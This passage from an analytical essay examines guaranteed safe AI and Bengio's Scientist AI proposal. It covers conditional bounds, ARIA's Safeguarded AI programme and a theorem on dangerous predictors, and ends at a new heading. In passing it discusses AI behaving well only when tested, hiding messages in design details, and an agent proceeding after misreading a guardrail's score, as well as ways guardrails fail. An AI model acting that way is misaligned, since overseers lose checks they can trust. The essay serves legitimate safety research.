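*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* finds the same pattern in another part of the Scientist AI proposal. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could easily turn their non-agentic predictor into an agent by adding software around it. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that a trivial loop of code is enough to turn AI tools into agents. The note concludes that this safety argument depends on a commitment by whoever runs the system, which no theorem about the predictor's training can secure. That's true, but the argument isn't circular, because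 an inspector can check, without assuming that the predictor is safe, whether anyone has connected it to software that acts on its answers. The charge of circularity fits realizability much better, because no comparable inspection would reveal a missing theory. Even there, the note doesn't reject the bound and calls it an honest first step.

### The word "guarantee"

Statisticians routinely use "guarantee" for conditional results. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a guarantee means that a learned rule will probably be right most of the time. Suppose the water company wants to detect leaking joints from sound recordings. It has 1,000 candidate rules and picks one that makes no mistakes on 200 test recordings. A rule that is wrong more than 5 percent of the time would pass this test with a probability of at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. With 1,000 candidates, the chance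 that at least one such rule passes is at most about 3.5 percent. So the company can be more than 95 percent confident that its rule is wrong at most 5 percent of the time, provided that the test recordings and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution.

This guarantee doesn't require a perfect rule to be among the 1,000. If all of them are bad, probably none will pass the test, and the company will notice. The Bayesian bound does need a true theory on its list, because the system can produce a reassuring number even when every theory there is false.

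Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error margins to the output of any predictor, has a different condition. Suppose the company has a program that forecasts daily water demand. The company lists the program's errors on 99 days that were not used in training and finds the 90th smallest. The next day's error then has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than that one. The proof assumes that the 100 days are exchangeable, meaning that their data would be equally probable in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places are low enough. If a large factory opens overnight, the days are no longer exchangeable and the 90 percent figure is no longer justified.

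*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, describes conformal prediction as offering mathematical guarantees, but "only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in the real world". These two claims are consistent because a statistical guarantee is the inference from the assumptions to the bound, and that inference can be valid even when the assumptions are doubtful.

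In ordinary speech, a guarantee is a promise about what will happen, and some critics hold guaranteed safe AI to that meaning. In one online discussion, a defender suggested that very capable AI systems should have no influence on people's minds except by achieving goals agreed in advance. A critic replied that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, which was "not the level of assurance I want" from something called guaranteed safe AI. The defender had already raised one such danger, that an AI might hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design. The defender proposed penalizing needlessly complicated designs in training, expected this to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and hoped to test it in an experiment. The critic pointed out that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, and suggested a better label would be "We haven't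 yet found a way in which this is unsafe".

The critic was right about the label, because an expectation that a penalty will work, even one supported by an experiment, isn't a bound proved under any assumptions. It therefore isn't a guarantee even in the statistical sense. Some supporters also dislike the name. One researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI commented under Ammann's reply that they see it as a source of several imperfect layers of protection, and that "guaranteed" is a misnomer.

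Comparing the bound to a shop's guarantee counts against using the word "guarantee" for it, although another participant in these debates likes the word because shops guarantee their goods too. A shop that guarantees a kettle promises to repair or refund it if it breaks. The customer doesn't need to examine the shop's assumptions about kettles, because the shop pays if they are wrong. A theorem includes no such promise. If the water main bursts for a reason that was not on the list, the theorem is still correct, and the people in the flooded street bear the cost unless someone else has agreed to pay.

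In the discussion of a post about self-driving cars, Dietterich proposed the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The post's author liked the idea and changed the title to *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*.

If everyone said "conditional bound" instead of "guarantee", Dickson's complaint about zero failure rates and Hatfield-Dodds's remark about monitoring would no longer apply. The weaker version of the circularity objection would still apply, because people would still need a reason to believe the condition. Hatfield-Dodds could also still doubt that anyone can produce models that are both sound and informative, or verify nontrivial safety properties.

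Hatfield-Dodds has bet $10,000 on this doubt, against $1,000 from a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. The bet concerns a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it. The design must be open to anyone who wants to attack it and allow at least a thousand different keys. Hatfield-Dodds wins if no such design exists by the end of 2026, or if its makers have produced fewer than three working copies. The co-author wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have seriously tried to pick the lock and failed. While the two were settling the terms, one onlooker asked whether using a purpose-built device that works in some surprising way would count as picking. Another replied that any definition of picking would have unanticipated loopholes, and that finding a sound definition was a large part of the difficulty.

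## The case that explicit assumptions still reduce risk

A conditional bound helps only people who have some reason to believe its condition. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI make four claims in reply, drawn mainly from the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that every safety method depends on assumptions that may be false, and that their approach makes those assumptions easier to check by writing them down so outsiders can examine them. They also argue that engineers can correct an explicit model piece by piece and reuse it, and that a guarantee can be useful without being certain.

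### Every method has assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that if doubts about a model's accuracy were decisive, they would count against any strategy for making AI safe. Test results are a reliable guide only if conditions stay the same, as in the self-driving car example. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards, and its test results would look the same as a safe system's.

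Defenders of the bound are right that a critic can't reject it merely because its assumptions might fail. But some methods need fewer assumptions than others, or more plausible ones. For example, a water company could fit a relief valve that opens at 8 bar. It would then have to assume that the valve opens and that the water main can withstand 8 bar, which is far less than a complete theory of how the main ages. Ammann claims only that it is "not immediately clear" that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches do.

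The 2024 paper goes further, arguing that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure this by any method. The relief valve looks like a counterexample, though a defender could say that the company's two beliefs about the valve are themselves a small world model. That reply saves the argument, but the argument then does not support the very large world models that an AI working in many domains would need.

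Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI is capable enough to be dangerous, good world models must be possible. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would be impossible in a world too chaotic to predict. However, causing harm requires much less prediction than preventing it. An AI that sets out to burst the main can pick one plan whose results are easy to foresee, while the guardrail has to bound the harm from any plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can extract.

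### Degrees of guarantee

Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, answered Dickson's complaint about zero failure rates in a comment that Ammann cites. He wrote that the approach does not guarantee a zero failure rate, because its guarantees are relative to a formal model that can include several kinds of uncertainty.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier separately, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked.

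| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known ones | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
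| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
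| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough to read |

The numbers don't correspond across the columns, and a high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 10 verifier could supply a short, readable proof about a level 1 simulator that nobody understands. World-model level 5 comes closest to an unconditional guarantee. A proof that a program never outputs more than one character doesn't depend on the world outside the computer. But whether that character can do harm depends on what the program is connected to, and judging that requires a world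 model.

Ammann distinguishes three kinds of proof. A yes-or-no proof establishes that a statement is true, for example, that two pumps never run at the same time. A proof of a sound bound establishes that a probability is no higher than some number, for example, that the pressure has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 8 bar this year. A proof of convergence establishes only that a calculation would arrive at a correct bound if it ran forever. After a week, the calculation might give 1 percent and still have missed a group of possibilities in which the risk is higher. Ammann accepts that convergence is weaker, but says that one can trust the result more as computing power grows. Convergence alone doesn't ensure this, because an estimate can get worse for a while and still converge.

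The Bayesian bound on harm can be of either of the last two kinds. If the posteriors are exact, the bound is sound except for the tolerated chance δ that the true theory drops out of the cautious set, so it comes close to verifier level 9. If a neural network estimates the posteriors, we can expect convergence at best for now, which Ammann puts at levels 6 and 7. The 2024 paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this, but it falls short of what the paper counts as strong. A proved limit on the network's error after finite computation would raise the bound to about level 8. The paper puts the world model in Bengio's approach at level 2, or level 4 if it passes additional checks.

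### What outsiders can examine

In other safety-critical industries, developers who assess risks with probabilities have to state all the assumptions behind their figures, and regulators can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI. They mention redundant components, such as different sensors on a car. Suppose the water company has two pressure sensors, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one day in a million. An inspector can do little with that final figure alone, but if the company also states that it assumed independence, the inspector can examine the sensors and may find that both get their power from the same cable.

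The paper also points out that countries have ratified nuclear treaties partly because they could verify each other's activities without trusting each other. Proofs that anyone can check might do the same for agreements about AI. A program of a few hundred lines can check the proofs, so people would only have to read the assumptions, which some developers already publish. Proofcraft (2026), for instance, announced a completed proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, keeps applications isolated from one another on a common type of processor, and linked it to a public list of assumptions.

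The claim about the sensors is both explicit and auditable, but an assumption can be explicit without being auditable. It is explicit if someone has stated it exactly, and auditable if other people can find out, with reasonable effort, what it implies and whether to believe it.

A prior over computer programs may be explicit but impractical to check. The rule that each additional bit of length halves a program's weight fits on one line, but there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and an auditor who read a billion of them per second would need 80 trillion years. There is no general shortcut, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, and it follows that none can determine for every program whether it will ever predict harm. The assumption that one of these programs describes the world and has enough weight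 is as explicit as the claim about the sensors, but an auditor can't check it by inspecting a cable.

If the company used a neural network, it could publish every number in the network and still nobody could tell whether the network allows for careless contractors. Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of large AI models intractable to reason about, and Ammann largely agrees. But she replies that guaranteed safe AI seeks guarantees about a formal world model, which might contain some small networks but nothing close to the size of those models. This is a good defense of the version she prefers, in which human experts can read the whole model, but it doesn't help Scientist AI, which would use large networks to generate and weigh its theories.

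Auditors can still partly check a learned generator of theories. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed. They would also encourage it to produce theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error, so that people could read a sample. An auditor of the water company's network could check whether it accounts for corrosion, subsidence and digging. This would reveal hazards that the company had overlooked, but only if the auditor had thought of them.

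The 2024 paper argues that a world model can be much simpler than the AI it is used to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. But this comparison holds less well for most of the world. The paper says it is doubtful that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. It suggests instead listing the ways people might behave, without probabilities, and requiring safety under each of them. So the case for auditing is strongest for human-written models of well-understood systems, and much weaker for the open-ended settings in which the Bayesian bound is supposed to apply.

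### Correction and reuse

If inspectors find that worn joints burst twice as often as theory B predicts, the water company can change B and recalculate. If the company instead used a single network trained to forecast bursts, it would have to retrain the network and retest everything, because retraining might have changed other answers too. One researcher commented under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that if every module and every connection between modules has its own guarantee, any remaining error must lie in the world model or the specification. This narrows the search considerably, but the critics have always expected errors in those two places.

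Reuse would also make safety testing cheaper. Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers must pay for thorough tests again with every new AI system, which tempts them to test less thoroughly. With a finished specification and a scalable method of verification, checking the next system should cost much less. But developers would reuse any errors too. If forty water companies adopt a model that ignores contractors, all their guardrails will underestimate the risk when a contractor digs near a main, whereas forty separate models would probably have had different gaps.

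Correcting a model piece by piece also requires knowing which piece is wrong. A wrong number in theory B is easy to fix once an inspector has found it. But if a theory is missing, every piece already in the model may be fine, and the company has to notice the omission before it can add the theory.

### Useful without being certain

In a footnote, the 2024 paper shows how a proof can be useful even if the model behind it may be wrong. Suppose the company proves that a pump controller meets its specification according to the model, and believes that the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given hour. The controller then has at least a 99.8 percent chance of meeting the specification for a day, but only 42 percent for a year. The paper therefore suggests approving AI systems for limited periods, after which they stop or switch to a safe mode unless someone verifies them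 again. Repeating the same proof every morning would leave the yearly figure at 42 percent, so each renewal would have to include re-examining the model. Someone also has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure from experience, since it isn't part of the proof, and that is hard to do for kinds of events that have never happened.

Software provides better evidence. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications, and a separate program checked its proofs. Anthropic says the project found hundreds of hidden bugs. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary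 testing had missed it. Claude also repaired errors and wrote new proofs for the repaired code, so this kind of piecemeal correction works in practice.

Anthropic stresses that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux. Finding the bugs was still useful. But software is a favourable case, because engineers designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction does, while nobody has a comparable description of a water main, let alone of the people who live above it.

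Even for software, someone has to say what the program should do. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, now co-leads a start-up that builds AI to verify software. Metz adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

### Omohundro's appeal to Gödel

In his comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro makes a stronger claim for proofs. He thinks a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness, though he doesn't think formal verification makes safety easy. Elsewhere he uses Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that a safe system always has a proof of its safety, so if no proof exists, the system must have a flaw.

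The theorem concerns axioms written in first-order logic, the standard language of formal proof. A model of the axioms is a situation in which they are all true. The theorem guarantees that any statement true in every model can be proved from the axioms. The real world is at most one of these models, so a statement can be true in the real world and still have no proof from them.

For example, suppose the axioms say that a valve cuts off the pump at 8 bar as long as the valve has power. Suppose also that the town never has a power cut, so the pressure never exceeds 8 bar. The axioms don't rule out power cuts, so there is a model in which the valve fails, and the company can't prove that the pressure stays within the limit. It could add an axiom saying that the power never fails. The proof would then depend on that axiom, and the company would need a reason to believe it.

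Adding true axioms doesn't always help. A computer with unlimited memory could search for a contradiction in the company's axioms and open a drain valve if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve will stay shut forever, but the axioms can't prove this. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that consistent axioms that include ordinary arithmetic, and that a computer could list, can't prove their own consistency. Nobody would build this system, but it shows that the absence of a proof doesn't imply a flaw. Even when a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find, because the completeness theorem doesn't limit proof length.

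Omohundro's weaker point, that one should be suspicious when a proof is missing, still holds. Engineers who fail to prove that the pressure stays below 8 bar may trace the problem to the power supply and fit a battery. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a real case, in which DeepMind used an AI system to prove some security properties of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. When researchers ran the system on older versions with known faults, it identified the faults and showed that no proof was possible while they remained.

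### ARIA's programme

The main public test of guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers that verify what it does.

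Both aims have changed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the necessary machine learning because AI had advanced faster than he expected and he thought many of the required capabilities would soon arrive anyway. The money went to open-source tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. In a revised thesis, Ammann adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also attributes the change to faster progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

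ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects continue. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA now concentrates its demonstrations on cybersecurity, with eight projects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Martínez Suñé leads the science and technology.

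ARIA asks new applicants for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system. The attackers can look for weaknesses outside the stated threat model, which the proof cannot reveal. The projects may well make important software safer, but ARIA reports no finished gatekeeper for an open-ended domain, and success in cybersecurity would be only weak evidence that one is possible. A commenter on Ammann's earlier reply to critics said that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda, and later added that it can be part of one.

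The revised thesis also treats auditing as an unsolved problem. As AI systems write more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme funds research on tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For scientific models with uncertain causes, as in epidemiology, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would be a much weaker result, since the water company's three theories are each consistent but at most one is true.

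## Promising safety relative to the system's evidence instead of the world

A guardrail at the water company could let a dangerous action through because the posterior is wrong, for instance because no theory accounts for a contractor digging in the wrong place. It could also do so because the neural network's risk estimate is low when the risk under the posterior is high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) addresses only the second failure. It argues that training is very unlikely to produce a network that repeatedly understates risk in the specific pattern that some large harm requires. As the paper notes, its theorems do not settle the separate question of whether the posterior captures the real hazards.

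Their 2024 bound was about the harm from an action, whereas the 2026 theorem limits the probability that a training run ends with a dangerous predictor. The 2026 paper still assumes that the hypotheses include a true theory, and defends this with the Church–Turing thesis, but the theorem's proof does not use that assumption.

### The posterior as the training target

The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, software sorts the data. It enters direct measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said something. If a company's brochure claims that the old main is sound, the data record only that the company wrote this, and the predictor has to work out how likely the claim is to be true. The aim is a system that explains human writing without imitating it, and so doesn't pick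 up the goals people express. Bengio and colleagues say what the sorting must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which is zero only if every answer equals the posterior probability. The posterior is called honest because its answers depend on the prior, the hypotheses and the data, and not on what would happen if someone heard them. An honest answer can still be badly wrong. In the earlier example, the posterior-weighted average put the chance of a burst at 0.0053 when the true chance was 0.10, and the loss does not penalize a predictor for reporting 0.0053.

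### Training that ignores consequences

Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that it never rewards, ranks or selects predictors for what happens when people use their answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates why with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict Brazil's result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A predictor rewarded for forecasts that came true after their release would have a similar incentive. This requirement rules out some common engineering practices. For example, the water company could not try out five saved versions of the predictor and keep the one with the fewest bursts, but it could record the bursts as observations and train a new predictor on the larger data set.

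The predictor may still answer questions about the effects of its own answers. It has to, because the guardrail depends on them.

The paper also defines the requirement formally, using exchanges of future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely, such as swapping heads and tails in every coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its exchanged counterpart alike. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the point to position 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could steer the point to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many such exchanges would turn a given harm into something else. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical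 caveat but do not analyse it. They also concede that checking the requirement by observing a system's answers is difficult.

### Answering or abstaining

Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause one of the outcomes the designers have marked as harmful, so the system returns no prediction.

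The paper measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of harm, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The guardrail therefore limits the factor by which the odds can increase. A rise in probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 counts the same as a rise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11.

This comparison assumes that withholding the answer is the cautious choice. If an engineer asks whether a main is about to burst, saying nothing may be the most dangerous thing the system can do. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

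### The theorem

A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, over the whole period of deployment, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answers. The designers choose A_safe. The odds are calculated from the posterior, so if the posterior gives careless contractors no weight, a predictor whose answers lead a contractor to dig into the main does not count as dangerous.

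Training starts from a network with random settings. To follow what it does, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into loss bands, so that the members of a band are about equally far from the posterior. They then define two factors:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the settings are still random.
- C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band.

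Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose there are three bands and C_bad is 50. (The numbers are invented.)

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training, per million | Highest possible share after training, per million | Chance that the trained predictor is in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 200 | 0.1 |
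| Medium | 2 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Low | 1 | 50 | 0.6 |

The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is the average of the shares after training, weighted by the last column. This is at most 80 in a million. The theorem applies the worst case to every band, which gives a looser bound of 50 × 4, or 200 in a million. The general proof uses the same calculation. In every band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the weighted average.

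The bands are there because training is supposed to make accurate predictors far more common than they were at the start. The theorem allows any such increase and restricts only how far training may favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with about the same loss.

### How much the theorem leaves to argument

The proof requires that C_bad be finite and that training never produce anything that was impossible at the start. It does not depend on consequence-invariance. The inequality would also hold for a system whose makers rewarded it for causing harm, although C_bad would then be enormous. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is a million, the upper bound on the probability is 1, which is vacuous. Any reassurance therefore has to come from reasons to think that both factors are small.

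For C_bad, the reason is that no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, for example if they lie where the optimiser moves most easily. For R_shell, the reason is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together, and few predictors make exactly those errors. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes a similar point about agentic predictors, which he thinks occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

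An appendix to the 2026 paper treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question. If every direction is equally likely, and 10,000 out of a million questions matter for some harm, those 10,000 account for about 1 percent of the total squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they account for 2 percent or more is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every direction is equally likely. Bengio and colleagues do not make this assumption in general, and they warn that the errors behind a harm can become much less rare if they lie along directions in which predictors can vary widely with little change in loss. A neural network uses the same internal features to answer many questions, so its errors tend to come in groups. Geometry alone can't determine how large these groups are in real networks.

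### The chatbot example

One of the paper's examples is a mental-health chatbot that could severely damage the mental health of many users who were well when they started. For this to happen, the guardrail would have to wrongly accept a long series of replies. Suppose there are 100 users and 100 critical replies to each, and that 1 percent of the predictors in a band would misjudge any given reply. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that misjudge all 10,000 replies is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

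Bengio and colleagues call the 1 percent illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. They are right about independence, because R_shell is defined as the actual share of dangerous predictors, however their errors are related. But this also means that 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is an estimate of R_shell only if the errors are close to independent.

A shared cause of error makes such a failure far more likely. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 treats any gentle, encouraging reply as harmless, and therefore misjudges each critical reply with a probability of 99.9 percent. About one in 22,000 of these flawed predictors will misjudge all 10,000 replies. That is one in 22 million of all predictors, which is still rare but nearly 20,000 orders of magnitude more than the paper's figure. If the flaw makes the errors certain, the share is one in 1,000, however many replies the harm requires.

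A predictor with this flaw would probably have a higher loss and so land in a higher band, because the paper requires training to give real weight to questions about safety. But this doesn't reduce R_shell, which is the largest share in any band. It helps only with the finer bound in the appendix, which weights each band by how likely training is to be in it, as in the calculation that gave 80 in a million.

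The guardrail's comparison also allows a much simpler failure. A predictor that answers 50 percent to everything gives the same probability of harm whether or not the chatbot's reply goes out, so the guardrail registers no increase and, with any threshold above zero, accepts every reply. If the unguarded chatbot is dangerous enough under the posterior, this predictor is dangerous too, without any coordination. Many untrained networks behave roughly this way. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting with outputs near one half can help, since missing a danger would require a low estimate of risk. This is true of a guardrail with a fixed limit on risk, but theirs uses the difference between two estimates. For the chatbot, then, R_shell could be close to 1 in the band where training begins, and the theorem would give no useful bound, even if the fully trained predictor were excellent. The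 problem is less serious when the system releases only its own answers, as in the paper's formal definitions, because answering 50 percent to everything is then mostly useless rather than harmful.

### Trying to measure the two factors

Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice, so they propose a way to refute claims about these factors. Researchers would initialise and train many predictors independently, sort them by loss, and search narrow bands of loss for dangerous ones, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute a claim that dangerous predictors are rare there.

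Finding none would prove much less. As with the self-driving car's test miles, ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 clean training runs. Nobody could afford that many runs of a very large model, and the resulting bound would still be far above the tiny probabilities in the geometric argument. The paper acknowledges that such probes cannot certify a small R_shell on their own, which would require structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling.

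Sampling is hard for R_shell in particular, because it concerns predictors with random settings. A random network has practically no chance of being as accurate as a trained one, so researchers could draw networks for years without getting one in the low-loss bands. The paper mentions methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, which might help. The posterior also defines which predictors are dangerous, and nobody can compute it for a realistic system, so testers would have to use a substitute definition of danger and hope that it picks out roughly the same predictors.

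The most practical proposal, which concerns C_bad, is to compare predictors with similar losses and check whether anything the optimiser responds to, such as the gradient or curvature of the loss, predicts which of them are dangerous by the substitute definition. A strong correlation would mean that training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. Researchers could start with toy systems whose posterior is known, though a reassuring result there might not carry over to large networks.

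### Whether the ideal posterior is safe enough

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler argument. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded predictor should behave like the posterior behind the same guardrail. If the guarded posterior is safe, the guarded predictor becomes safe in the limit.

This requires an assumption that Bengio and colleagues call guardrail adequacy, which is that the ideal posterior, deployed behind the guardrail, itself keeps the total increase in log-odds within A_safe. The guardrail's threshold for single answers doesn't ensure this. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of some disaster by 0.01, which is below the threshold, and the increases add up. After 1,000 answers, the odds are about 22,000 times what they were, and a risk of one in a million has become about 1 in 46. Bengio and colleagues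 suggest dividing a total budget among the answers, which would work if someone first proved how the individual increases combine.

The main theorem in effect needs this assumption too. If the ideal posterior broke the limit, most predictors very close to it would probably break it as well. The lowest loss band would then consist largely of dangerous predictors, R_shell would be near 1, and better training would make the system more dangerous. Even when the assumption holds, it limits only the risk as the posterior estimates it, so a system can pass this test by a wide margin and still expose people to a hazard that nothing in its data indicated.

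### What the narrower promise gains and gives up

The paper's claim does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a single bad forecast about a rare type of pipe. Nor does it cover people who misuse accurate answers, or someone who designs the prior or selects the data so that the posterior itself steers towards harm. It also excludes hostile queries, groups of interacting predictors and agents built on top of the predictor. The designers must also define harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis.

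LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, fairly describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It also presents Scientist AI as the ideal way to monitor the most advanced AI systems. The theorem only partly supports that use, because it does not cover the safety of the larger system.

Promising safety relative to the system's evidence leaves a problem that more computing power can reduce. Most guarantees in machine learning have to bridge a gap between the training data and the conditions of use, which may change. Here the posterior is both the target of training and the standard for judging deployment, so the only gap is between the network and the posterior. The theorem would still hold if someone started selling a transmitter that confuses autonomous cars.

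For the same reason, it gives the people in those cars no information about their chance of a crash. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". If its factors are small, the theorem supports a narrower claim, that the network is unlikely to conceal a danger that its evidence reveals. Safety also requires the evidence to reveal the danger. The narrower guarantee is still worth having, because a system that misreported its own evidence would undermine every other use of a world model, including the cautious bound.

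### Criticism and later work

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, raises two relevant objections, although it seems to address the 2025 proposal. If someone asked how to cure cancer, an honest answer might include building an AI agent to do it, and following that advice could be dangerous. The guardrail is meant to withhold such answers, but it will do so only if the posterior assigns a high enough probability to harm.

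The post also argues that no amount of passively collected data can settle which causal model is right without experiments or causal assumptions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. Another participant objected that a system relying on what people have written about causes would index human knowledge rather than do science. This objection is too strong if it means that the predictor could learn nothing about causes, because its data can include the results of experiments. It has more force for new kinds of events on which nobody has experimented, where the posterior may remain divided between rival causal models. The guardrail must then either abstain often or accept risks it can't estimate well.

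*AI Safety* (September 2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system and recommends adding independent verification and operational controls. These additions complement the theorem because they can catch honest mistakes and misuse, which it does not cover.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent that misread a guardrail's forecast. The agent was handling an appeal to have a video restored, and consulted a guardrail called SafePred before acting. SafePred returned a risk score of zero, along with advice to come up with a safer next action. The forecast of no risk led the agent to conclude that it had met all the procedural conditions, which the score did not measure, and it went ahead with its original plan. This is a single case, and LawZero's guardrail would block actions instead of advising. But the 2026 theorem treats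 the release of an answer as an event with consequences, so an adequate posterior would have to account for misreadings like this one.

LawZero now has more money to build and test its predictor. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for a larger research team and computing infrastructure. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building the system.

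## Can the true theory be among the hypotheses, and at what price?

The 2026 theorem holds even if no hypothesis is true, but a guardrail can't block a danger that its posterior leaves out. In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the hypotheses include a true one.

### Every program as a hypothesis

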